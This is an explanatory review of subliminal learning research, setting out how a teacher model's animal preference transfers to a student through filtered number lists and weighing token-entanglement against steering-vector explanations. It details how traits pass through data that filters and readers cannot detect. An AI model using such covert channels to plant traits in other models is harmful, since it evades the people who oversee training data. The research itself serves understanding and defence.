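# Number Sequences and Transmitted Preferences: Token Entanglement or a Learned Concept?

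## How a preference passes from one model to another through lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, one language model, the student, acquires a trait of another, the teacher, by training on text that the teacher wrote but that does not express the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. In their main experiment, the teacher is a chat model instructed to love owls, and it writes only lists of numbers. After training on those lists, the student names the owl as its favourite animal more often than it did before. The lists, which serve as carrier data, contain only digits and separators.

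Other groups have since repeated the experiment on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, and have offered rival explanations. Some trace the effect to links between particular numbers and particular words at the model's output. Others think the student acquires an internal representation of the trait or absorbs the teacher's instruction. Sceptics regard the effect as a by-product of one way of training. All of them start from nearly the same procedure.

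### The procedure

The teacher is an ordinary chat model with an unusual system prompt, the text before a conversation that sets out how the model should behave. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) gives an owl version that begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." It then names owls as the model's favourite animal and instructs the model to show this love in its answers. The prompt does not change the teacher's weights, the numbers it learned in its original training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also used teachers with the preference trained into their weights. Later work has mostly used system prompts.

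The experimenters then ask the teacher to continue a short list of numbers. In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the request supplies 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more values of at most three digits each, separated by commas, with no other text. The owl teacher's reply begins 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. Each request and its reply form one training example. A program assembles the requests from stock phrases, so the wording varies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of possible requests at about 640,000.

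The replies are less random than the requests suggest. Hu and colleagues print one that falls steadily from 873 to 102. In another, from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), an owl-prompted Gemma model only shuffles and repeats the five numbers in the request. A filter removes every reply that contains anything besides numbers in the requested format, such as the word "hoot", but it cannot detect a slight preference for some numbers over others.

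The student starts as a fresh copy of the model that served as teacher, but it never receives the prompt about loving owls. The experimenters fine-tune it on the filtered examples, which means they continue its training on this small dataset. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights to make each token of the teacher's reply more probable, given the request. Only the reply counts towards the training loss.

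Most groups leave the student's original weights alone and use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a small addition to each weight matrix. Nief and colleagues write it as

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

where W₀ is the frozen original matrix, B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the addition. The rank r limits the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change. Take a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 entries, a size chosen here for illustration. Full fine-tuning would adjust 16 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

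Finally, the experimenters question the student about animals. A typical question is "Name your favorite animal using only one word." Cloud and colleagues wrote fifty such questions, all of which call for an animal's name, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reprints ten of them. Some ask directly for a favourite. Others ask indirectly, with "Which animal would you want as your mascot?" or a question about which animal the model would choose to be.

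### The usual protocol, and why the untrained rate matters

Studies of open-weight models commonly use about 10,000 filtered examples, LoRA at rank 8 and the fifty questions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes the same training setup, LoRA on a fixed sample of 10,000 sequences with loss on the completion only, and attributes it to Cloud and colleagues. Other settings vary. Van der Weijden and colleagues pass over the data three times, and Hu and colleagues ten times. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, pass over it twice in their main experiments and set α to 32, where the other two groups set it to 8. Such differences affect which animal preferences transfer, so a failure in one study need not contradict a success in another.

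Because a model's answers vary from one sample to the next, researchers ask the student each question many times. Nief and colleagues sample 100 answers per question, or 5,000 per student, and Feng and colleagues sample 20 per question. A program then searches each answer for the animal's name. The matching rules differ slightly, as Feng and colleagues accept the whole word in singular or plural, while Hu and colleagues also count "kitten" and "feline" for the cat. Nearly every claim about subliminal learning from numbers depends on the share of matching answers, which is called the student's preference rate.

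The rate is hard to interpret by itself, because chat models name some animals much more often than others even before anyone trains them on numbers. The table gives Nief and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba with about seven billion weights and the usual subject of these experiments. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Animal | Untrained model | Student at rank 8 | Rise in points | Ratio |
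|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.3% | 10.9% | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 22.8% | 18.1 | 4.9 |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 20.8% | 11.9 | 2.3 |
| Cat | 9.5% | 39.0% | 29.5 | 4.1 |

The wolf and eagle students end at similar rates, but the eagle's starting rate was about half the wolf's. The owl has the smallest rise in percentage points but the largest proportional rise. A ranking of animals by how well they transfer therefore needs to specify which measure it uses, and it can't be based on final rates alone.

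Hu and colleagues found that Qwen, with the teacher's prompt and no training, names the target animal in 98% of answers, averaged over cat, dog, eagle and owl. With an empty prompt or Qwen's default one, the average is 4 or 5%. Compared with these figures, the rank-8 students in the table have acquired part of the teacher's behaviour, and for the owl a rather small part.

The untrained model is an imperfect baseline, because training on number lists could change a chat model's answers about animals whatever the teacher's prompt was. Careful studies therefore add a control student, which trains on lists that the same model generated without the animal prompt. If the owl student names owls more often than the control student does, the difference must come from the owl prompt's effect on the numbers.

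### What the 2026 reproduction found

Van der Weijden and colleagues reran the number experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with Cloud and colleagues' own code. They used ten animals: dog, dragon, dragonfly, eagle, elephant, lion, panda, phoenix, tiger and wolf. They had each teacher write 30,000 completions, kept 10,000 of them, and trained five students on each set. They could not revisit the experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning of that model. This is a real loss because Nief and colleagues describe the effects as strong and consistent on OpenAI's models but much patchier on open-weight models, and OpenAI never disclosed how its fine-tuning service worked.

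The general finding held up on Qwen, where training on an animal's number lists tended to raise the rate at which the student named that animal. The untrained model already named the dragon more often than in the original, and the dragon's rate rose more in absolute terms, though not necessarily in proportion. The effects for eagle, panda and phoenix were slightly larger than Cloud and colleagues had reported.

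In contrast, students trained on elephant, dog or tiger lists named their animal less often than the control student did. This may be partly because fewer of their replies were valid answers. Before training, and in the control students, about 99% of Qwen's replies to the animal questions were valid. After training on an animal teacher's lists, only about half were, and the rest neither named an animal cleanly nor refused. Feng and colleagues similarly describe students that give "Qwen" as their favourite animal. Such a reply lowers the measured rate for every animal, which is one of several weaknesses of these questions.

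The reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues leaves two gaps. First, it omits the students trained on lists for other animals, which Cloud and colleagues included in their figure. That condition directly tests whether owl lists favour owls in particular, so this part of the original result has not been replicated. Second, the five students for each animal all trained on the same 10,000 lists and differed only in their training seed. Nief and colleagues, who generated fresh lists under six seeds, found that most of the variation in the effect comes from the lists. The reproduction's confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow to show how much the effect would vary with a new set of owl lists.

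The same study also looked for the preference in the numbers themselves. Some numbers are unusually common in Qwen's lists, mostly those with consecutive digits such as 123 and 678, but they are common with or without the panda prompt. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at telling panda lists from control lists, where 0.5 is chance. Van der Weijden and colleagues infer that no specific number gives rise to the preference. That seems too strong. The panda preference was among those that transferred, so the two sets of lists must differ, and a difference too faint to classify a single list can still add up over 10,000 of them.

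They were also surprised that the effect grew as the numbers got shorter, for every animal except the panda. They had expected lists of one-digit numbers to carry less of the preference than lists of three-digit numbers, because a teacher has less room to vary its choices. They suggest that a smaller set of possible numbers concentrates the signal in fewer tokens. Whatever the reason, the result is hard to reconcile with any explanation that relies on whole three-digit numbers, since a one-digit list contains none.

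### Which animals and which models

In every study, transfer varies by animal. Nief and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues found it in open-weight models only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief and colleagues also found it for eagles, owls and wolves, most strongly at ranks above 8, but not for dolphins. Blank and colleagues tested sixteen animals on Qwen and found no transfer for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs.

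Some of these failures are due to the training recipe more than to the animal. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, a preference for peacocks transferred to the students after ten passes over the data but not after two. Feng and colleagues, who tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each LoRA rank, report transfer at low ranks for all four animals they tried, including dogs and dolphins. A fixed list of which animal preferences transfer through numbers would therefore be unreliable. A good explanation has to cover why, under the same recipe, a preference for cats transfers and a preference for frogs does not.

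The effect varies at least as much between models. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a weaker effect in Google's Gemma 3 than in Qwen, and almost none in Mistral's Ministral 8B. The standard recipe also had almost no effect on Meta's Llama 3.1 in experiments by Nief and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues.

Transfer also depends on whether teacher and student are copies of the same model. Cloud and colleagues held that transfer through numbers requires a shared base model, but Feng and colleagues have since observed weak transfer between different base models. A shared base model therefore probably makes transfer work far better but isn't required. Transfer between different models is stronger in a related experiment where the teacher answers ordinary instructions in prose. However, later investigators found faint traces of the preference in that prose, which human readers and language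 models could often identify, so the experiment is poor evidence about transfer through numbers alone.

The dependence on a shared model shows that whatever the lists carry depends heavily on the particular weights that produced them. It rules out a coded message about owls that any capable reader could decipher, because a different model of similar ability should learn from such a message about as well. According to Hu and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues also showed that language models that simply read the lists cannot tell which animal the teacher had in its prompt.

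### Two readings of a higher rate

To see what could have changed inside the student, it helps to follow how a model chooses its next token. At every token position each layer of the model computes a hidden state, a long vector of activations that sums up what the model has worked out so far. The model also stores one fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding row. At the last layer it multiplies the hidden state by each row, and the product is that token's score, or logit. A function called softmax then turns all the scores into probabilities:

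logit(t) = uₜ · h

p(t) = exp(logit(t)) / Σᵥ exp(logit(v))

Here h is the final hidden state after rescaling, uₜ is the unembedding row of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The probabilities are sensitive to a change in even one logit. Suppose the vocabulary held only "cat", "dog" and "owl", with made-up logits of 2, 2 and 0. "Owl" would have a probability of about 6%, and "cat" and "dog" about 47% each. Adding 2 to the logit for "owl" would bring all three to about 33%, even though the logits for "cat" and "dog" had not changed.

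In the standard recipe, LoRA changes the layers that compute the hidden state and leaves the unembedding rows frozen. Because the row for "owl" does not change, a higher logit for "owl" can only come from a different hidden state. The two readings below share this premise but differ in how they interpret the change in the hidden state.

On the token reading, the student acquires only a higher score for the word "owl". Amir Zur and colleagues proposed the mechanism, which they call token entanglement. As Nief and colleagues summarize it, when a model's score for "owl" rises, so do its scores for certain unrelated number tokens, such as "087", and the link works in both directions. The teacher's prompt raises its score for "owl", so the linked numbers appear more often in its lists. The student learns to write those numbers more often, which also raises its score for "owl".

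On the concept reading, the student has an internal state that works like an instruction to love owls. Blank and colleagues hold a similar view. They argue that the prompt shifts the teacher's hidden states in a certain direction, and that training on the lists builds a similar shift into the student. This shift happens earlier in the computation than the scoring of words, and one of its effects is to also raise the score of "owl".

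The importance of a shared base model is consistent with both token entanglement and a learned concept. Unembedding rows and the directions along which hidden states represent things are both specific to a model, so a student with different weights should learn the preference poorly under either explanation.

Both explanations predict that the student will answer "owl" when asked to name its favourite animal in one word, but their predictions differ for other questions. If only the word's score has risen, "owl" should become more likely wherever an animal's name would fit, even in reply to a question about the animal the model likes least. If the student behaves as if it loved owls, it should give "owl" less often in reply to that question, and the preference might also affect answers that never contain the word.

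## The token view: certain numbers are tied to certain words

Zur, Loftus and colleagues first set out the token view in full in a 2025 blog post, *It's Owl in the Numbers*. They presented it as a hypothesis backed by initial experiments, mostly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The hypothesis starts from a limit on what the last layer of a language model can express.

### The softmax bottleneck

A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but its hidden state has only thousands of entries. If all the unembedding rows were at right angles to one another, the model could raise the logit of "owl" without changing any other logit. A space of 4,000 dimensions can hold only 4,000 such rows, so in a model with 50,000 tokens some rows must overlap. When two rows overlap, moving the hidden state towards one raises the logits of both. This constraint is known as the softmax bottleneck.

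Zur and colleagues infer that when a model told to love owls is asked for its favourite animal, it can't give "owl" all the probability and must leave a little for unrelated tokens. Softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so this remaining probability proves little by itself. The softmax bottleneck matters because it affects which unrelated tokens become more likely when "owl" does.

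But the shortage of dimensions doesn't force any strong link. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from 0 at right angles to 1 for the same direction. For the illustrative sizes above, the Welch bound guarantees only that some pair of rows has a similarity of at least 0.015 in absolute value. Rows pointing in random directions would typically overlap by about as much. A strong link between "owl" and one particular number would have to come from how training arranged the rows, and Zur and colleagues do say that tokens become entangled during training.

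Even a weak link might be enough, though. Suppose a prompt raises the logit of "owl" by 8, roughly enough to raise the word's probability from 2% to 98%. If a number's row is as long as the row for "owl" and has a similarity of 0.015 to it, the number's logit would rise by 0.12. That would make the number about 13% more likely relative to one with no link, a difference that could show up in 10,000 lists.

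### From "owl" to "087" and back

Zur and colleagues propose a chain of three steps. The prompt raises the probability of "owl" in the teacher even while it writes numbers, the higher probability of "owl" raises the probability of "087", and training on "087" raises the probability of "owl" in the student.

A toy example with made-up figures shows the arithmetic. The hidden state has two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens. The row for "owl" is (1, 0), the row for "087" is (0.3, 0.95) and the row for "412" is (−0.2, 0.98). The rows for the two numbers are similar, but the row for "087" points slightly towards the row for "owl" and the row for "412" points slightly away from it.

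Suppose the prompt moves the teacher's hidden state by 2 units along the row for "owl". The logit of "087" rises by 0.6 and the logit of "412" falls by 0.4, so the gap between them grows by 1. This multiplies the odds of "087" against "412" by e, or about 2.7. Although nobody asked the teacher to prefer any number, it now writes "087" more often.

The student sees only the numbers. To raise the probability of a token t that occurs in its training data, fine-tuning pushes the hidden state along

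∂ log p(t) / ∂h = uₜ − Σᵥ p(v) uᵥ

which is the token's own row minus the average of all the rows, weighted by their current probabilities. When the choice is only between "087" and "412", this direction is parallel to the difference between their rows, (0.5, −0.03). That is almost the direction of "owl". The student needs to move about four times this difference to match the teacher's odds, and the table shows the result.

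| Token | Change in the teacher's logit | Change in the student's logit |
|---|---|---|
| owl | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| 087 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| 412 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The student has recovered the teacher's whole preference for "owl" from the relative frequency of two numbers. This would be harder in a real model. The toy case has only two dimensions, so the difference between the two number rows was almost certain to line up with "owl". In thousands of dimensions, the student could learn only a small part of the teacher's shift from one pair of numbers and would have to combine many pairs. The toy case also uses two numbers that lean towards "owl" by different amounts. If "087" and "412" leaned towards it equally, the prompt would leave their odds unchanged and the student would learn nothing about owls from them. On this account, an animal's preference transfers well if its row lines up with some number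 rows more than others, and that could vary a good deal from animal to animal.

### The assumption about context

The toy case also has a single hidden state, whereas a real model computes a new one at every position. The student learns its preference for "087" in the middle of number lists, but the experimenters test it on a question about animals. Fine-tuning changes how the student computes its hidden states, but the training loss rewards the change only in number lists. The hypothesis therefore needs the further assumption that a shift learned on number prompts carries over to the animal question.

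The first step similarly assumes that the teacher's prompt moves the hidden state towards "owl" even while the teacher writes numbers. This is fairly plausible, since the instruction to think about owls all the time stays in the context throughout. The student has no such prompt. A low-rank addition to its weights may tend to produce shifts that apply everywhere, because it has little capacity for different changes in different contexts, but neither the bottleneck nor the overlap between rows guarantees this.

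The assumption also makes the token view more similar to its main rival, the concept view. If fine-tuning adds nearly the same shift to the hidden state in every context, the student has acquired something like a general internal direction. The token view holds that this direction matters because it points along the output row for "owl", while the concept view holds that it matters because later layers use it as a representation of loving owls.

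### How rare numbers can carry a preference

"087" remains an unlikely token even under the owl prompt. Zur and colleagues argue that the teacher's dataset, at around 30,000 samples, is large enough to make up for this. They compare the process to statistical leakage, in which a student learns information about its teacher that isn't explicit in its training examples.

They cite *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (2025), in which Behrens and Zdeborová trained a small teacher network to memorise points in a plane, each with a random label of 1, 2 or 3. The pair then trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the rest. Because the labels were random, those of the training points could not help predict the others. Students that saw only the labels scored about 30% on the unseen points, roughly chance. Students trained on soft labels, the teacher's full set of probabilities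 for each point, scored about 50%, because the probabilities leaked part of what the teacher had memorised about the other points.

The leak depended on how much detail the soft labels preserved. In a second experiment, Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers on modular addition and varied the temperature, a setting that flattens the teacher's probabilities when high and pushes them towards a single answer when low. At a high temperature, students that had seen enough examples could recover all the memorised answers that the experimenters had held back, but at a low temperature their performance no longer depended on the teacher.

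A list of numbers contains no probabilities, only the tokens that the teacher happened to pick. But the picks are random draws from those probabilities. If the teacher gives token t the probability q(t) and the student gives it p(t), the student's loss on one draw is −log p(t), and over many draws the average approaches

−Σₜ q(t) log p(t)

This is the loss for training on the soft labels. So sampled text carries the same information as the probabilities, with noise that shrinks as the dataset grows. If the teacher always wrote its most likely token, the information in the other probabilities would be lost. But the requests vary, so the student rarely gets two draws from the same distribution. It has to pool what it learns across thousands of slightly different contexts, which again requires shifts that carry over from one context to another.

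The argument explains how a faint preference can survive in the data, but it doesn't favour the token view over other explanations. Behrens and Zdeborová's networks had no overlapping rows for owls and numbers, and their students still recovered what the teacher had learned. Leakage would also occur if the numbers reflected a deeper change in the teacher.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* measures a more direct form of leakage in Pythia-160M, a small open model. The student learns to match the teacher's ten most probable tokens at each position, so training can expose it to the teacher's score for an animal's name even where the text contains no animal. A teacher that preferred bears placed words for bears among its top ten more than a hundred times as often as the untuned model did. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but did not eliminate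 it. So most of the preference leaked through the names themselves, which can't happen with filtered number lists. The rest must have come through other tokens, as the entanglement hypothesis requires, but this could happen without any overlap between rows.

### Subliminal prompting

To find a number linked to the owl, Zur and colleagues give the model the owl prompt, ask for its favourite animal and inspect the probabilities for the next token. "Owl" ranks first, and they look further down the list for the most probable number.

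*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026), which builds on their work, uses a slightly different rule, pairing each animal with the numbers whose probability rises most under the prompt. It gives 087 for owls and 747 for eagles as the standard pairs. This rule is safer because a number that is likely in every context could rank highest for many animals without a special link to any of them. However, 747 is also the name of an airliner, so its link with eagles may reflect an ordinary association in the training text rather than an accident of the output layer.

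If the link works in both directions, pushing the model towards the number should make it more likely to name the animal. Zur and colleagues tested this with subliminal prompting, which involves no training. They told the model in its system prompt that it loved a number and then asked for its favourite animal. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) gives a full version of the procedure, in which the number replaces the animal in the usual prompt and the model continues a reply that begins "My favorite animal is the".

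Putting 087 in the prompt made "owl", which previously had a probability of about 1%, one of the five most likely tokens. The largest effect Zur and colleagues report came from telling Qwen that it loved the number 23, which raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%.

The result for the cat is almost too large for the proposed mechanism. For "cat" to go from 1% to 90%, its logit must rise by about 6.8 relative to the other candidates. If the rows for "cat" and "23" had the same length and a similarity of 0.3, about as in the toy case, a push along the row for "23" large enough to do this would raise the logit of "23" by more than 20. The model might well answer with the number instead. Either the overlap is much stronger than 0.3, or the number in the prompt also affects the choice of animal through the layers below the output.

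Velmurugan found evidence of such an effect in Meta's Llama 3.1. He ran the model on two number prompts, copied the hidden state at the answer position from one run into the other, and checked which prompt the final animal scores followed. Copying the state halfway through the 70-billion-parameter model gave a coefficient of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the copied state completely controlled the scores. At the same relative depth in the 8-billion-parameter model, the coefficient was only 0.04. In the larger model, at least, much of the computation linking number to animal happens well before the output layer.

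Zur and colleagues also compared subliminal prompting with Cloud and colleagues' published fine-tuning results for 18 animals. Prompting worked for 12 and fine-tuning for 7. Both methods succeeded with the bear, the cat and the penguin, and both failed with the bull, the dog and the lion. Zur and colleagues conclude that entanglement drives both, and suggest that fine-tuning may fail when no number is strongly linked to the animal.

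The agreement is suggestive, but it could have other explanations. Qwen may be easier to steer toward some animals than others by any method, whether a prompt, a training set or a change to the hidden states. The failures are also less firm than they looked in 2025, because Feng and colleagues later obtained transfer for dogs by tuning the learning rate. The lack of a strongly linked number therefore can't fully explain why earlier students failed to pick up the preference for dogs.

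### Traces in the training data

Subliminal prompting shows that a number in the prompt can make a model more likely to name an animal, but the hypothesis also requires the linked numbers to be more common in the teacher's lists. Zur and colleagues tested this on the datasets that Cloud and colleagues had generated with Qwen. For each animal, they divided the frequency of its linked numbers in its own dataset by their frequency in the other animals' datasets. For most animals, this ratio was higher than expected by chance.

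They then compared every animal's numbers with every dataset. In most cases, an animal's numbers were most overrepresented in that animal's own dataset, so counting them was enough to identify the teacher's preferred animal. The method failed for a few animals, including the elephant, whose preference also transfers poorly in fine-tuning.

The frequency ratio can succeed because it pools a whole dataset, whereas van der Weijden and colleagues' classifier judged single lists and did little better than chance. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 lists of ten numbers each, and a particular number normally makes up 0.1% of the entries. It would occur about 100 times, give or take 10. If the teacher's prompt made it 40% more common, it would occur about 140 times, well outside the expected variation. But about 99 lists in 100 would still not contain it, and a classifier judging one of those lists would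 have no evidence to use.

The frequency ratios are good evidence that the teacher's preference affects how often certain numbers appear in its lists. They are much weaker evidence that these numbers cause the student to prefer the animal, because a prompt that changes the frequency of a few numbers probably changes many other things about the lists. Order seems to be one of them, because Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling numbers across replies removed most of the transfer without changing the numbers' overall frequencies.

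### Removing the unlikely tokens

If unlikely tokens carry the preference, a teacher that never writes them should pass on less of it. Zur and colleagues restricted the teacher's choices in two ways. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a fixed total probability. Threshold sampling excludes every token whose probability falls below a cut-off.

They tested the second method on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, with the owl as the target. With a probability cut-off of 0.05, the success rate of subliminal learning fell from 60% to about 28%. This cut-off is severe for number lists because only tokens that the teacher strongly favoured at a given position could pass. If a model spread its probability evenly over a thousand three-digit numbers, each would have 0.1%, a fiftieth of the cut-off.

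Zur and colleagues concede that unlikely tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it. They suggest that some linked numbers may be more probable than they had assumed, or that other mechanisms may also transmit the preference. Part of the 28% may also reflect how often the model names owls without any such training.

The drop has more than one possible explanation. Threshold sampling removes every unlikely token, not just the numbers linked to owls, so it discards most of the detail in the teacher's probabilities, whatever that detail reflects. Any explanation in which the student learns from small differences between teachers predicts some drop. A sharper test would remove only the linked numbers. Zur and colleagues propose such a filter as a future defence, and later researchers have run similar experiments. Their results count against entanglement as the main way the preference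 is transmitted.

### The workshop paper and the output rows

The new version of the research promised in the blog post appeared as "Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning" at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models compute their outputs. Its main addition concerns the output layer. The post had explained the links by overlapping rows but had reported no measurement of the overlap. Velmurugan credits the later work with showing that the fixed similarity between rows helps to identify which numbers work in a prompt, and with a two-way protocol in which animals raise the probability of numbers and vice versa. Chauhan, in another blog post, also describes the paper as attributing the effect to cosine similarity between unembedding rows.

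Row similarity is a firmer test of the hypothesis because researchers can compute it from the weights without running a prompt. Velmurugan computed it between 18 animals and 1,110 numbers in the two Llama 3.1 models. It correlated with how much the number prompt raised the animal's probability, but only at 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger. The effects of the two directions of prompting were about as weakly correlated, at 0.11 and 0.08.

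A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation between numbers, so row similarity is a poor general guide to what a number prompt will do. Of these two models, it was a poorer guide in the larger one. Zur and colleagues could still be right, because they claim strong links only for a few numbers per animal, and an average over more than a thousand numbers could hide those links.

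Differences in how models split numbers into tokens pose a more awkward problem. Llama 3.1 stores every number of up to three digits as a single token, so "087" has an unembedding row that can overlap with the row for "owl". Qwen models split numbers into digits, so "087" becomes three tokens and has no row of its own. Yet Zur and colleagues report most of their results on Qwen2.5-7B. An overlap between one row for "23" and one row for "cat" therefore can't explain the connection between 23 and the cat in that model.

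Velmurugan looked for the two-way link in two small Qwen3 models by scoring all the digits of each number in sequence. For three-digit numbers the correlation was about −0.05 in both models, so the weak positive link in Llama did not reappear. Averaging the score over the digits and pooling numbers of different lengths produced a positive correlation of up to 0.23. But this came from differences between one-, two- and three-digit numbers, and it vanished when Velmurugan compared numbers of the same length. The two Qwen3 models are much smaller than Qwen2.5-7B and differ from Llama in more than their tokens, so the result doesn't show that splitting the numbers removes the link.

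The hypothesis could still hold for Qwen as a claim about digits. Nief and colleagues use "entangled" in this looser sense, for a preference tied to the teacher's whole distribution of digits rather than to particular numbers. That would fit van der Weijden and colleagues' finding that lists of one-digit numbers transfer most preferences better than longer numbers do. But the output layer's ten digit rows have at most nine independent differences between them, so the choice of digit at any one position can reveal the teacher's shift along only nine of several thousand directions. The student would have to get the rest from how the choice changes with the preceding digits, which depends on the layers that compute the hidden state.

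The evidence for overlapping rows is stronger where the carrier or the trait consists of single tokens. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* studies students that pick up a teacher's bias towards particular answer letters in multiple-choice questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the geometry of the output rows predicted which letters would transfer most strongly. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) goes further by changing the rows. Its students learn from a teacher's probabilities over meaningless input, and the experimenters then replace the output row of the trait's token with rows whose overlap was chosen in advance. Nothing leaked through a row without overlap, and across 27 rows the gain in the logit rose with the overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The paper also found this route in number lists, but it was not the dominant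 one there.

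## The concept view: the student acquires an internal direction for the trait

Overlapping output rows seem to account for only part of what number lists transmit, so the rest must come from the layers that compute the hidden state. Blank and colleagues explain this remainder with a steering vector, a fixed vector that changes a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states. Other researchers had already found steering vectors for refusing requests and for adopting particular personas. Blank and colleagues hold that the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector and that the student learns this vector from the numbers, a process they call steering vector distillation.

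### Turning a prompt into a vector

To measure what the prompt does, they run the untrained model twice on the same number request, once with a prompt about loving cats and once with a neutral prompt. They record the hidden state at the marker that opens the model's reply, subtract the second from the first, and average the difference over many requests. A similar subtraction gives the student's vector:

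v_teacher = average of [h(cat prompt, request) − h(neutral prompt, request)]

v_student = average of [h_student(neutral prompt, request) − h(neutral prompt, request)]

Here h without a subscript comes from the untrained model. Averaging keeps the effects the prompt has on every request and cancels most of those it has on only some. If the prompt changed the hidden state differently for each request, the average would be a poor substitute for the prompt.

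Blank and colleagues tested how well untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct predicts the cat teacher's lists. Its average loss was 0.727 per token. Adding the vector at the reply marker reduced the loss to 0.682, while the actual prompt reduced it to about 0.586. The vector, added at that one position, therefore reproduced about a third of the prompt's effect on this measure.

Even so, the vector seems to account for most of the transmitted preference. When Blank and colleagues kept the cat prompt but removed v_teacher from the teacher's hidden states, students trained on the resulting lists acquired almost none of the preference. When they dropped the prompt and added the vector instead, students named cats far more often than the untrained model did.

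### A similar direction in the student

The main experiments used Qwen and Google's Gemma 3 4B. During the first 1,000 training steps, Blank and colleagues repeatedly computed the cosine similarity between v_teacher and the shift in the student's hidden states since training began, averaged over all layers. The similarity rose steadily for every trait but stayed at about 0.1 for control students, which were trained on lists from a neutral prompt.

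All the teacher vectors came from number requests, so they might have shared a component unrelated to any animal. To rule this out, Blank and colleagues subtracted the average over all traits from each vector. Matching teachers and students still had very similar vectors, while mismatched pairs typically had a similarity near zero.

They also tested whether the student's vector causes its behaviour. Adding v_student to the untrained model made it express the preference much more often. In the trained student, replacing the component of the hidden state along v_student with its value in the untrained model removed over half of the preference.

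Neither test recovered the whole effect, and Blank and colleagues don't claim that either would. In the abstract listed by ICML, they write that a single steering vector mediates subliminal learning, but in the full paper they write "primarily mediated", which fits the results better.

The choice of settings is another reason for caution. One test on Qwen used the vector from layer 10, added at every layer with a strength of 0.6. Another used the vector from layer 23, added only at that layer with a strength of 3. The best-performing layer was selected on held-out data, which is a reasonable way to find out whether any such vector works, but it doesn't show where in the network the student's own computation uses the direction.

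The structure of LoRA suggests why training might produce something like a steering vector. Any change to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple terms, so that its effect on an input x is

ΔW x = σ₁ a₁ (b₁ · x) + σ₂ a₂ (b₂ · x) + …

The first term always adds the direction a₁, and the input determines only how much. Nief and colleagues kept just this term of each trained adapter and, for adapters of rank below 64, recovered most of the preference. If b₁ · x is about the same for most inputs, the term adds a nearly constant vector. If b₁ · x varies, the student has a direction that certain contexts activate.

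### Why some preferences transfer and others don't

The concept view can explain why a preference for cats transfers and a preference for frogs doesn't. Blank and colleagues computed a teacher vector for each of their sixteen animals and added it to untrained Qwen. The more often the vector made Qwen name the animal, the more often a student trained on number lists tended to name it, with a correlation of 0.75. For the four animals whose preferences failed to transfer, including frogs, the vector never made Qwen name the animal. Peacocks fit the pattern only after ten passes over the data. Their vector worked well, and after the tenth pass the student named them at close to the rate under steering. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

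Blank and colleagues conclude that a preference fails to transfer when a steering vector approximates its prompt poorly. But they measured whether the vector changes behaviour, which isn't quite the same as how closely it matches the prompt's effect on the hidden states. Qwen may also be easier to push towards some animals by any method, which could explain the correlation. The same objection applied to Zur and colleagues' comparison of prompting with fine-tuning.

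A separate experiment gives the account firmer support. Instead of using a prompt, Blank and colleagues made teachers by adding vectors directly to the model while it wrote numbers. Some vectors were random, and others represented traits such as happiness, talking like a pirate or writing concisely. A third group came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into many candidate features.

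In every case, the student learned the vector. Its hidden states moved in the vector's direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.5 within 1,000 steps, and it became better at predicting text from the steered teacher. Its visible behaviour changed only when the vector had a clear effect on the teacher's ordinary prose. Two of the trait vectors, for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, were so weak that the teacher showed the trait less than 20% of the time, and the trait did not appear in the student.

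A student that never names frogs may still have acquired its teacher's direction, if that direction doesn't affect answers about animals. A preference rate near the baseline therefore can't show that nothing was transmitted. Applying this to a teacher prompted to love frogs is an inference, because the experiment used steered teachers.

### How numbers can carry a meaningful direction

On this account, adding a vector has a meaningful effect, such as making the model talk about cats, and side effects specific to the model's weights, such as making some digits slightly more likely after others. Filtering the lists removes the meaningful effect but leaves the side effects. A student with the same weights can reproduce those side effects by learning the vector, which also produces the meaningful effect.

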